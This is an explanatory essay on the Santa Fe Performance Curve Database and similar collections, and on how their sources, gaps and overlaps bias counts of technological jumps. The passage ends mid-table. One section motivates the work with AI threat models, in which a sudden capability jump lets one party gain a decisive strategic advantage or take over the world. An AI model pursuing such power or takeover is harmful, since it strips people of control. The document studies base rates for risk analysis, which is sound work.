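# The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database and similar collections: what they contain and how their biases affect measured jumps in technology

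## What these databases are and why jumps are counted in them

A technology performance database records how the cost or capability of particular products changed over the years. The best known is the Santa Fe Performance Curve Database, which researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and their collaborators compiled from published sources. It consists mostly of yearly costs for products such as industrial chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. Economists use it for forecasting. For example, if solar panels have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for thirty years, economists want to know how far to trust that rate for the next ten.

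Other people use the same figures to find out how often a technology jumps well ahead of its own trend. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, hosts a tidy version that comes mostly from the Santa Fe collection, so anyone with a spreadsheet can count the jumps in an afternoon. But nobody gathered the figures for this purpose, so the count depends heavily on choices that the collectors made for other reasons.

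### How to read a performance curve

A performance curve is a record of a technology's cost or performance over time, or against the total quantity that producers have made so far. For example, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of solar modules (the panels without installation) as $256 per watt in 1956, about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 1980 onwards, the price fell by about 10% a year on average. On a logarithmic scale, that decline is roughly a straight line, with some fluctuations.

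The price per watt is a unit cost, meaning the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a product. Functional performance is how well a technology does its job in physical terms, such as the share of sunlight that a solar module turns into electricity. The two can change separately, since a factory may learn to make the same panel for less. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, the study that introduced the Santa Fe data, concede that no single number measures how good a technology is. People care about a computer's speed, storage capacity, size, price and looks, for example. The study uses unit cost because it applies to many different technologies.

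To compare one year with the next, analysts usually take the log change, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of two successive values. A fall from $2.00 to $1.80 is a log change of about -0.1, and so is a fall from $1.00 to $0.90. Equal proportional changes give equal log changes, which suits a price that has dropped by a factor of more than two thousand. Log changes also add, so two successive changes of -0.1 make a total change of -0.2.

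The drift, μ, is the average of the yearly log changes, and it is negative when cost is falling. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of those changes. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of -0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so the typical deviation from the average is larger than the average yearly decline. If the changes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between -0.25 and +0.05, and the price rises in about one year in four.

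A jump is a single step much larger than expected from the earlier trend. If the price of solar modules halved in one year, the log change would be -0.69, which is about four volatilities beyond the drift and equal to almost seven years of ordinary progress. The same step would be unremarkable for a technology whose cost usually halves every year.

A lasting change in the drift differs from a jump, though people often confuse the two. A count of jumps can miss such a change entirely. If solar prices began to fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the yearly change in log price would be about -0.22, which is within one volatility of the old drift, so no single year would stand out. Yet after ten years the price would be about a ninth of its starting level, compared with about a third under the old trend.

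Two rules of thumb describe the trend. The first is the generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time: p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), where p is the cost and t the number of years. It extends Gordon Moore's observation about transistors on a chip to technology at large. The second is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant fraction with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936, based on aeroplanes.

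These two theories, one based on time and the other on experience, are hard to tell apart in practice. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that if cumulative production grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same number of years, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and cost drops 10% a year, cost drops about 27% per doubling. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series they had.

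The choice of trend affects the count of jumps when production surges. Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles twice in one year. Wright's law then predicts a 36% fall in cost. On a time trend of 10% a year, that fall would take about four years, so it looks like a jump relative to the time trend even though it is what Wright's law predicts.

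### A collection for testing forecasts

Nagy and colleagues built the database to find out which of six rules best forecasts technology costs: the generalised Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule on which cost depends only on the current year's output, and two combinations. They tested the rules by hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to a past date, forecasting later costs, and measuring the error in logarithms. One of the combinations fitted the past well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. Of the remaining five, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed much less between these rules than between technologies.

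Farmer and Lafond wanted error bars on their forecasts as well as a best guess. They treated the log of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus the drift μ and a random shock of typical size K. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less certain. They pooled the forecast errors from 53 technologies to attach probabilities to a forecast for any one of them. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

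Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the earlier points and forecast from that line, whereas Farmer and Lafond forecast from the latest point. After a sudden fall in cost, the first method predicts a return towards the old line, while the second starts from the new level. The first method can also produce a jump in the forecast that does not reflect any change in the technology. In the 2013 study, the forecast for solar electricity begins with a sharp one-year drop only because recent costs had risen above the fitted line. Anyone who measures jumps as departures from a regression line runs the same risk.

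The forecasters' choices were sensible for forecasting, but several cause trouble when the data are used to count jumps. Comparing Wright's law with Moore's law requires both cost and production figures, so Nagy and colleagues included a series only if it had both for at least ten years without a gap. They also required the unit to keep the same function throughout. A technology that replaces its predecessor by doing the job in a quite different way may well fail that condition, and such replacements are an obvious place to look for jumps.

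Random errors in the data can create false jumps, because they don't cancel in a count of extremes. If someone copied one year's price at half its true value, the series would show a large fall followed by a large rise, and a spreadsheet would count the fall as a breakthrough. Nagy and colleagues accept that their data contain significant errors, but argue that with many independent series the biases should be random rather than systematic. They add that crude data only makes forecasting harder, which makes their success more impressive. This is a fair argument about average forecast error, but it doesn't apply to a count of jumps.

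Farmer and Lafond also note several real breaks in their data, where a trend clearly changed. They did not model these separately but included them in the forecast errors, and concluded that the breaks are not so large or so common as to spoil the forecasts. This does not establish that jumps are rare. A method can forecast well on average across dozens of technologies even if a few of them jump, and those few are what matter to someone worried about jumps.

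### Why people want a base rate for AI

Much of the interest in counting jumps comes from arguments about AI. The research group AI Impacts ran its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to learn how common large jumps are across technology in general. It wanted to use that frequency as a base rate, a starting estimate made before looking at the particulars of a case, and then adjust it using evidence about AI. The group measures a jump by calculating how many years the progress made in one step would have taken at the past rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed.

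AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the clearest account of why jumps matter. A jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. It would also make it more likely that a great deal depends on a single moment of deployment. Both scenarios arguably require a large jump, so how much effort to spend preparing for them depends on how likely a jump is. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* makes the weaker claim that a takeover of the world could happen without a step change in anything, but seems less likely that way.

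This debate depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often technologies have jumped in the past. One argument for expecting a jump is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so finding it would bring an enormous gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. Another argument is that once a developer has one advanced system, it can run a huge number of copies at little extra cost. The reply is that almost every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so if this caused jumps, they would be everywhere. Both replies rely on jumps having been rare, and would be weak if jumps turned out to be common.

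When AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low", it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years and had not finished looking. After a wider search, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) concluded that jumps were more common than the group's earlier work had suggested, though still not very common. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, their search was better suited to finding examples than to estimating frequency, and AI Impacts treats the result as a loose upper bound.

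Grace's open questions include what a more random sample of trends would look like and how step sizes are distributed when small steps are included. The Santa Fe data looks useful for both because its collectors did not choose technologies for their dramatic progress, and its series include years of little change as well as years of large change. But the collectors took whatever published figures they could get, so the sample is not random.

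Another attempt, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, relied on its author's own judgement of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. A commenter objected that with enough archival digging, almost anything can be made to look continuous on some graph, and that what matters is whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they make decisions. The objection applies to every such project. The author replied that radar was counted as a jump despite its many intermediate versions, and that it plainly disrupted German submarine warfare. But the commenter has a point about the limits of base rates. The frequency of jumps in unit cost is evidence about unit cost, and it takes a further argument to infer how surprised a government or a rival firm would be.

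Commenters in the same thread disagreed about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. One side said it was on trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The other agreed that it was probably not a jump, but pointed out that a model can be on trend in perplexity and still jump in reasoning or writing code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post written with Tom Cunningham for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast. Two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring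 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling in the growth rate of one of the indexes to April 2024. These are all changes in the rate of progress, so a strict count of jumps would record none of them.

Getting a usable number from such collections takes several checks, in order. The first is what the collection contains, because that limits what any count could show. The second is how jumps are calculated, since measuring them in years and in volatilities can rank the same steps differently. The next checks are what the metric measures, which technologies the collectors selected, and how far apart the observations are. Only then does it make sense to divide the number of jumps by technology-years (one technology-year is one yearly change in one technology's series) and apply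 the resulting rate to AI.

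## What the Santa Fe database contains

Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute had assembled the database by July 2012, when they posted a preprint that used it to compare forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The journal version appeared in February 2013. The US National Science Foundation paid for the work and Boeing contributed, though Nagy and colleagues state that the funders had no role in collecting or analysing the data. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Nagy wrote of "the data accumulated so far", so the collection was probably meant to grow.

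People now use the name for several overlapping datasets, with 62, 66, 53 and 51 series. The differences between them are small but can add or remove a jump, so readers need to know which dataset a count of jumps came from.

### Where to get the data

The easiest source is Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), a chart page that still offered its data as a spreadsheet in summer 2026. The spreadsheet covers 1929 to 2013 and contains the 66 series that Farmer and Lafond assembled. Nagy's team put the original database on a Santa Fe Institute website, but it is safer not to rely on that site still working.

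The download has costs but no production figures. A user can compare each technology with its own trend over time, but needs the original database or the publications behind it to test Wright's law or to find out whether a sudden fall in cost came with a surge in output.

Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* (2023), a copy on a data-sharing site, gives the unit of every series. It has one row for each of 85 years and one column for each of 66 technologies, or 5,610 cells in all. If the series are as long as Farmer and Lafond report, only 1,256 of those cells are filled and the rest are blank. A formula that treats blanks as zeros will therefore calculate a 100% fall at the end of nearly every series.

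The units vary from dollars per pound to yen, so levels aren't comparable across columns. Log changes are, because the unit cancels, but they still include any inflation in the prices. Baselight's list gives no base year for four of the series measured in money: concentrating solar power, laser diodes, onshore gas pipelines and Danish wind turbines. If any of these is in current prices, part of its drift is inflation, so the price basis needs checking before the series is used.

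### How 62 series became 66, 53 and 51

Nagy and colleagues took whatever data they could find in research articles, government reports and market research, requiring only a constant unit and at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. They ended up with 62 datasets, each with one value per year and covering 10 to 39 years, which they sorted into chemicals, hardware, energy and other.

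The rule against missing years makes jumps easier to count, because every step covers one year. But the 62 datasets cover fewer than 62 distinct technologies. One of the solar datasets is called Photovoltaics2, so there was presumably at least one other photovoltaics dataset.

Farmer and Lafond removed such near-duplicates, keeping whichever series was longer or of better quality, and added data from elsewhere, ending up with 66 series. They used only 53 for their forecasts, leaving out 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement. The next version comes from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which returned to forecasting from production as well as time and so needed production figures.

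| Version | Series | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | Cost and production for every series; 10 to 39 years |
| Farmer and Lafond, full set | 66 | Near-duplicates out, other data in; production not required; 8 to 79 yearly values |
| Farmer and Lafond, forecasting set | 53 | Only technologies with a clear improvement |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | DNA sequencing and electric ranges out; years without production figures removed |

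The 66 series in the Our World in Data file differ from the original 62 by more than four additions, and several break the 2013 study's rules, so those rules can't be relied on to describe the file. The milk series has 79 yearly values, twice the longest span in the 2013 study. DNA sequencing has no production figures. Five chemicals (carbon black, isopropyl alcohol, sodium hydrosulfite, sorbitol and titanium dioxide) have only eight or nine values.

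Lafond and colleagues went from 53 technologies to 51 by dropping DNA sequencing, for lack of production data, and electric ranges, because production had not grown, which broke their method of estimating earlier output. Those two removals account for the total, but the list of 51 also differs from Farmer and Lafond's 66 in including ethylene glycol and omitting concentrating solar power, apparently because one replaced the other.

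The removal of single years is a bigger problem for counting jumps. In the later of the two lists, 15 series are one year shorter, while the solar module series grew from 34 values to 41. Drift and volatility barely change for most of the shortened series, but for laser diodes the drift goes from -0.36 to -0.29 and the volatility from 0.29 to 0.20.

The two averages give a rough estimate of the missing change. Twelve yearly changes averaging -0.36 add up to about -4.3, and eleven averaging -0.29 add up to about -3.2. If the rest of the series stayed the same, the missing change was about -1.1, a price fall of around two-thirds in one year. That is about four volatilities beyond the drift of the remaining years. If it was the first step in the series, there was no earlier trend for it to break, so it might not qualify as a jump. But nobody could find it in the later version, which lacks it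 for a reason unrelated to how laser diodes improved.

Forecasters can ignore differences like this. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time with 26 technologies chosen at random from their 53, and their forecast errors grew with time in the same way. A count of jumps is more sensitive to which technologies are included, because one series may contain several jumps.

### What the 66 series cover

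Chemicals make up almost two-thirds of the collection. The table below uses Farmer and Lafond's sector labels. Each series has one fewer yearly change than it has yearly values, because there is no earlier value to compare the first one with.

| Sector | Series | Values per series | Yearly changes in total | Series in the 53 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 8–40 | 619 | 39 | Ammonia, polystyrene, aluminium |
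| Energy | 10 | 10–34 | 211 | 4 | Solar modules, crude oil, nuclear electricity |
| Food | 4 | 18–79 | 161 | 2 | Milk, corn, beer, cane sugar |
| Hardware | 4 | 13–38 | 104 | 4 | Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 21–22 | 83 | 3 | Cars, black-and-white televisions, cookers |
| Genomics | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 | DNA sequencing |
| Total | 66 | 8–79 | 1,190 | 53 | |

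The "Chemicals" group is broad enough to include metals such as aluminium, magnesium and titanium, but most of its products are bulk materials that factories sell by the pound. A count over the whole database therefore mostly reflects yearly changes in the prices of these materials. Computing has four series, which supply about 9% of the yearly changes. The database has no series for aircraft, ships, weapons, medicines or software.

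The collection can supply at most 1,190 technology-years, one for each yearly change. The 53 series supply 949. Fewer are usable in practice, because the first few changes in a series have no earlier trend to depart from. If a user requires five earlier changes before judging a change, 860 of the 1,190 remain. If the user requires ten, 544 remain.

The loss is so large because most of the series are short. The median series has 16 yearly values, and half of the series have between 13 and 22. Only eight have more than 30: milk, primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors, memory chips, solar modules, corn and cane sugar. Those eight contain over a quarter of all the values. Ten or fifteen years of data is enough to show a technology improving, but is likely to miss an event that might happen once in several decades.

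Milk is by far the longest series. Its unit is the number of cows needed to produce a million pounds of milk, so it is one of the few series not measured in money. Milk provides 78 of the 949 yearly changes in the 53-series set, or about 8%, but a much larger share of the possible forecasts. Farmer and Lafond made a forecast from every feasible year to every later year, so the number of forecasts rises roughly with the square of a series' length. With a trend fitted to five yearly changes, milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 possible forecasts, about a third. Farmer and Lafond cut this share to a fifth by forecasting no more than 20 years ahead.

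Lafond and colleagues say they avoided very long series because these would supply too large a share of the forecast errors, but they kept milk, which has 78 values. I expect milk to lower the rate of jumps slightly, since it adds many years with only tiny changes.

### How fast and how steadily costs fall

The series differ enormously in drift and volatility. These six from Farmer and Lafond's list show the range:

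| Series | Yearly values | Drift (μ) | Volatility (K) | Typical yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | -0.84 | 0.83 | -57% |
| Transistors | 38 | -0.50 | 0.24 | -39% |
| Solar modules | 34 | -0.10 | 0.15 | -10% |
| Styrene (a plastics ingredient) | 15 | -0.07 | 0.05 | -7% |
| Milk | 79 | -0.02 | 0.02 | -2% |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | +14% |

The cost of transistors declined very fast with fairly small fluctuations, so it fell in almost every year. Nuclear electricity instead became about 14% more expensive in a typical year. A halving of cost within a year would be less than one volatility beyond the drift for transistors, but more than twelve for styrene.

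Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relationship and found that K, their measure of unsteadiness, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, with an R² of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect fit). They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

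The few very fast series probably have a strong influence on that line. A fit on logarithmic scales, which reduces their influence, has a lower R² of 0.73, but the relationship still looks real. As a result, anyone who defines a jump as a fixed percentage fall will find jumps mainly in hardware and genomics, because none of the 43 chemicals has a volatility above 0.15.

DNA sequencing is the most volatile series, with more than twice the volatility of the next, memory chips. Its cost fell by a factor of more than 20,000 in twelve yearly steps. The series was not part of the Santa Fe collection. Farmer and Lafond took it from Kris Wetterstrand's figures for the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, using one month from each year (September at first, then October) and adjusting for inflation. A count that includes it is therefore not strictly a count of the Santa Fe data, so the result is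 worth reporting both with and without it.

### Where the figures came from

Nagy's team took most of these costs from earlier publications rather than collecting them from producers. Many of those publications were studies of how costs fall with experience. An error or adjustment by an earlier author could therefore have carried over into the database and the spreadsheet that people download today.

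The most important of these publications is a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, a firm that promoted the experience curve as a guide to business strategy. Farmer and Lafond cite the book as the reason the chemical series stop abruptly at one date. Lafond and colleagues note that chemicals from the book make up a large part of their 51 series.

The chemical series seem to come from at least two sources, because their units differ. In Baselight's list, 34 of the 43 are in 1966 dollars per pound. The other nine are in 1958 dollars, as are crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, televisions and two kinds of cooker. A consulting firm might well have gathered that mix of products. The 34 may instead come from Marvin Lieberman's 1984 study of the chemical industry, which Farmer and Lafond credit as a source. This is a guess from the units, and Farmer and Lafond mention only the 1972 book when they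 explain the cutoff.

The cutoff limits most of the chemical evidence to the decades before the 1973 oil shock. Many of these products are made from oil or gas, so the following years would have severely tested their price trends. The industry was also expanding rapidly during the period the data cover. Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply that production of ethylene, a basic ingredient of plastics, grew by about 12% a year, and that of polyester fibre by about 30%. It is hard to know whether price trends would have been as steady in a shrinking industry.

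The energy series come from more scattered publications, including a 2001 survey of learning rates by McDonald and Schrattenholzer and papers on gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol and wind power. Solar module prices come from the public releases of three market research firms, and nuclear costs from two studies published in 2007 and 2009. Farmer and Lafond also list personal communications, which outside readers can't easily check.

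Some of these sources record costs and others prices, and many report yearly averages, whereas the DNA figures use a single month. Lafond and colleagues also warn that a database built from published experience curves is not a representative sample of technologies.

### Series that overlap

Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates, but three apparent pairs remain. In each pair, one series is in 1958 dollars and the other in 1966 dollars, which suggests the two came from different compilers.

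| Product | Series in 1958 dollars | Series in 1966 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Low-density polyethylene | 17 values, μ = -0.10, K = 0.06 | 15 values, μ = -0.08, K = 0.08 |
| Aluminium | 40 values, μ = -0.02, K = 0.08 | 17 values, μ = -0.02, K = 0.04 |
| Magnesium | 40 values, μ = -0.04, K = 0.09 | 19 values, μ = 0.00, K = 0.04 |

The metal series may not be exact duplicates. The longer ones are for "primary" aluminium and magnesium, meaning metal made from raw materials rather than scrap, while the shorter ones have no such label. There is no similar explanation for polyethylene. Both polyethylene series and both aluminium series remain in the sets of 53 and 51, but only the primary series remains for magnesium.

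If two series record the same price in the same year, one real jump will count twice. The pairs also show how much measured volatility depends on the source and the period. For example, a fall in the price of aluminium that goes 0.16 beyond the drift equals two volatilities in the longer series and four in the shorter one. With a threshold of three volatilities, the fall would count as a jump only in the shorter series.

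Other chemical series overlap less obviously, because some chemicals are ingredients of others. Manufacturers turn ethylene into polyethylene, vinyl chloride into PVC, and benzene into styrene and then polystyrene, and all of these are in the collection. A cheaper way of making benzene could lower several prices at about the same time. So the 43 chemical series are not all independent, which weakens the argument of Nagy and colleagues that errors across many independent series should be random.

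This affects the error bars on any rate of jumps more than the rate itself. Treating the 619 yearly changes in chemicals as independent trials would make the estimate look more precise than it is. It is better to group related products, or all the series from one publication, and measure how much the rate changes when each group is left out.

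## What the similar collections contain

Most of the Santa Fe series are short, most track cost and most cover bulk chemicals, so anyone counting jumps has good reason to use the four main alternatives too. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered measures of functional performance, some covering more than a century. Marketing researchers recorded the best product on sale each year for competing technologies, such as different kinds of monitor. An economist traced the power of computing machines back to calculation by hand. AI Impacts collected trends in which it thought jumps were likely.

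These groups disagree about whether technology improves smoothly or in steps. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how they recorded progress, so their conclusions are hard to compare without knowing what each group recorded.

### The MIT data on functional performance

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), Koh and Magee grouped energy technologies by whether they store, transport or transform energy, as they had done for information technologies in 2006. They built a database covering more than 100 years for each operation. Each series tracks an operation rather than a particular technology, so it continues when one technology replaces another. This makes it better suited to capturing jumps from replacement than a series on the price of one product.

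Even so, they found no discontinuities in capability for either energy or information, including when a new technology displaced an old one, and no clear levelling off. Information technology improved by 19–37% a year and energy technology by 3–13%. They attribute the gap partly to modularity: engineers can split an information device into parts and improve each separately, whereas losses and limits on efficiency tie the parts of an energy device together. The energy figures were also harder to find, and the measures harder to define.

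The result is good evidence that large jumps were rare in these broad functions, but weaker evidence that moderate ones were. On a logarithmic graph of a century of steady progress, a jump worth a hundred years would be as tall as the rest of the graph, so it would be obvious. A jump worth ten years would take up only about a tenth of the height and could be mistaken for ordinary scatter.

The MIT group later switched to a narrower unit, the technological domain, which is a set of devices that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Magee, Basnet and colleagues analysed 28 domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014). Most domains have more than one measure. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which draws on the MIT rates, counts 71 measures in total, while *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) counts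 73 in the 2014 version.

The narrower unit can hide jumps. Copper cable and optical fibre both carry information, but they rely on different knowledge and so belong to different domains. If switching from one to the other brought a sudden gain, neither domain's series would show it. The broad categories of 2006 and 2008 don't have this problem.

*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* quotes yearly rates of improvement of 14.3% for electrical transmission of information, 29.3% for genome sequencing and 36.3% for computer processors. Sequencing improves much faster in the Our World in Data file, where its cost falls by 57% in a typical year, so a dollar buys about 2.3 times as much as it did the year before. The two sequencing rates probably cover different periods and may use different measures. A step that tripled the amount of sequencing per dollar would equal about four years of progress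 at the paper's rate, but less than a year and a half at the Our World in Data rate.

The group's widest dataset consists mostly of rates inferred from patents, which readers can mistake for measurements. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives improvement rates for 1,757 domains, which together contain 97% of US patents. The rates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatment to 228.8% for one kind of network software. But researchers had measured performance directly in only about 30 domains, which hold less than 15% of the patents. For the rest, Singh and colleagues inferred the rate from how central a domain's patents are in the patent citation network. They note that long-term performance measurements are rare in software and clinical medicine.

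The 1,757 rates could help check whether an assumed drift is reasonable. They can't add to a count of jumps, because each domain has a single average rate and no year-by-year record. The sample for counting jumps is still the 30 or so domains with real measurements.

### Competing technologies in six markets

Marketing researchers took up the subject because a firm may back the wrong technology. Using a method that Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis had set out in 2005, Sood, James and colleagues collected data on 26 technologies in six markets for *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). They searched technical journals, white papers, press releases, company timelines, museum records and the annual reports of industry associations. For each technology and year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the feature they thought mattered most to buyers,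 but they left out price.

The markets were chosen to get long records and a variety of technologies, not for any known breakthrough. The oldest technology is the galvanic cell, introduced in 1780, and the newest date from the 2000s. The records run to 2009 and contain 804 technology-years out of a possible 901. One lighting technology had only one observation, so the analysis leaves it out and uses the other 25 technologies.

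In their data, performance often stays flat for years and then rises suddenly. They built a model around this pattern, called Step And Wait, which estimates how large the steps are and how long the waits between them last. Some of its estimates follow, with the steps converted from logarithms:

| Market and measure | Technology | Typical step: performance multiplies by | Typical wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
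| Lighting, lumens per watt | Incandescent bulb | 1.1 | 19.7 |
| Desktop memory, bytes per square inch | Magnetic | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Desktop memory, bytes per square inch | Optical | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Monitors, pixels per square inch | Liquid crystal (LCD) | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Printers, dots per square inch | Inkjet | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Data transfer, megabits per second | Copper and aluminium cable | 11.8 | 5.2 |
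| Car batteries, watt-hours per kilogram | Fuel cell | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Across the 25 technologies, the median wait is 4.5 years and the median step is an improvement of about 68%. Technologies in the same market tend to behave alike. More recent technologies have larger steps and shorter waits. Steps are smaller and waits are longer when more technologies compete.

The best evidence that the plateaus are real is a forecasting test in which Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data for each technology and tried to predict them. Their model had the lowest median error, at 0.20 without extra information about the technologies and 0.13 with it. The corresponding errors for an exponential trend were 0.45 and 0.30. Predicting no change had an error of 0.24, lower than every model except theirs. That forecast should have done badly if performance had been climbing steadily every year.

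The way they collected the data also favours plateaus, though, because they assumed that firms announce every improvement and that nothing improves between announcements. They filled in a missing year only if a later record confirmed that performance had not changed, and otherwise left it blank. But a manufacturer's unannounced bulb improvements of 1% a year would still appear as a flat line followed by a step.

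A related study, *Demystifying Disruption*, extends the sample to 36 technologies from seven markets. It is about which technologies displace others, so it is more useful for its additional series than for its conclusions about steps.

### Why one group found curves and another found steps

Koh and Magee describe progress as exponential and without discontinuities, while Sood and colleagues describe it as long waits broken by steps. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) gives the second view some support. In eleven series, taken from AI Impacts' own collection and the book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, it identifies 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. The researchers found these by looking at graphs, without a statistical test.

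Both descriptions could be true of the same technology. Suppose the best battery on sale stored 100 units of energy from 1950 until 1960, when a new one stored 200. In the data of Sood and colleagues, this would appear as nine years of no change and then a doubling. Singh and colleagues explain that the MIT trends use only record-breaking values, so the same history would become two points joined by a line rising at about 7% a year, with no visible plateau.

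A good statistical fit doesn't settle the matter either. Magee and colleagues report that all 28 domains have a high-quality fit between the logarithm of performance and time. Their standard for a good fit includes an r² above 0.7, where r² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. But a staircase can fit a straight line very well. For a perfectly regular staircase with N flat levels of equal length, and many observations on each level, the formula is

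r² = 1 − 1/N²

The r² is 0.99 with ten levels, 0.89 with three and 0.75 with two, so a technology that stood still, jumped once and then stood still again could clear the threshold of 0.7. Magee and colleagues also applied two statistical tests, a stricter standard than r² alone, but a technology can show a strong upward trend without having improved smoothly.

Most of the steps that Sood and colleagues found also shouldn't count as jumps when estimating a base rate. AI Impacts notes in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that if nothing improves for a hundred years and then a hundred years of expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. By that measure, a typical step after a typical wait is exactly on trend. For the median technology of the 25, a step would have to be about three times its usual size on a logarithmic scale to add ten years of progress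 beyond the trend. That would be roughly a fivefold improvement, compared with the usual 68%.

A search for unusual yearly log changes in the same data would give a very different answer, because most of the changes would be zero and nearly every step would stand out. Reading "technology moves in steps" as "technology often jumps ahead of its trend" would therefore be a mistake, as would adding the steps in these six markets to a count of jumps from somewhere else.

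### Nordhaus's series on computing

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers a single field over about a century and a half. It compares machines by how much computation they can do and what it costs, starting with calculation by hand. Nordhaus estimates that performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. The choice of standard has little effect on the average growth rate, which is about 21% a year at the low end and 24% at the high end if the improvement took 150 years.

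The average is misleading because growth accelerated sharply around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the work, estimates that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year.

This is mainly a change in drift, but it is so large that it would probably also show up as a jump. One year of growth at 55% equals 19 years at 2.3%, so the first year at the new rate would end 18 years ahead of the old trend. A researcher who kept using the pre-war trend would find another jump in every later year, so the number of jumps found depends heavily on when the researcher accepts that a new trend has begun.

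The break also seems to conflict with Koh and Magee's claim that information technology shows no discontinuities. They may have meant only that there were no sudden steps, which would be consistent with a change of pace. But their conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone worried about both.

Nordhaus published the 2007 data in a background spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* holds the figures from the 2001 version. AI Impacts extracted these from a PDF with a conversion program and checked them only by confirming that a graph of the result looked similar to the original. It also warns that the values appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, and it has not looked into why. If every value is too high by the same factor, the log changes are still correct. If the error affects only some of the machines, it would produce very large false jumps.

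The series has one point per machine rather than one per year, and it covers a single field. It is good for studying how one technology's rate of improvement changed, but it can't show how common such changes are.

### AI Impacts' collection of possible jumps

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty on its website. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes and noted their subjects. They then looked for data on each suggestion, favouring measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had clear figures. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

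AI Impacts' collection contains 38 trends in about 21 areas. Its subjects are much more varied than those of the other collections, and include bridge spans, cotton gins, explosives, chess programs, book production and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. Most trends track records, so their data points fall whenever someone set a new record. Some trends go back thousands of years, while the one for image recognition covers only 2010 to 2012. AI Impacts' researchers took some of the data ready-made and compiled the rest from secondary sources.

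Where a source was vague, the researchers recorded the value they could be confident of. If a machine achieved between 10 and 12 units, they wrote down 10, and if an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. This avoids overstating any single point, but a value recorded too low makes the next step look larger. They tried to note the cases where this would make a difference.

AI Impacts measures each discontinuity in years of progress at the past rate, and calls one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls one "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. The totals are:

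| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
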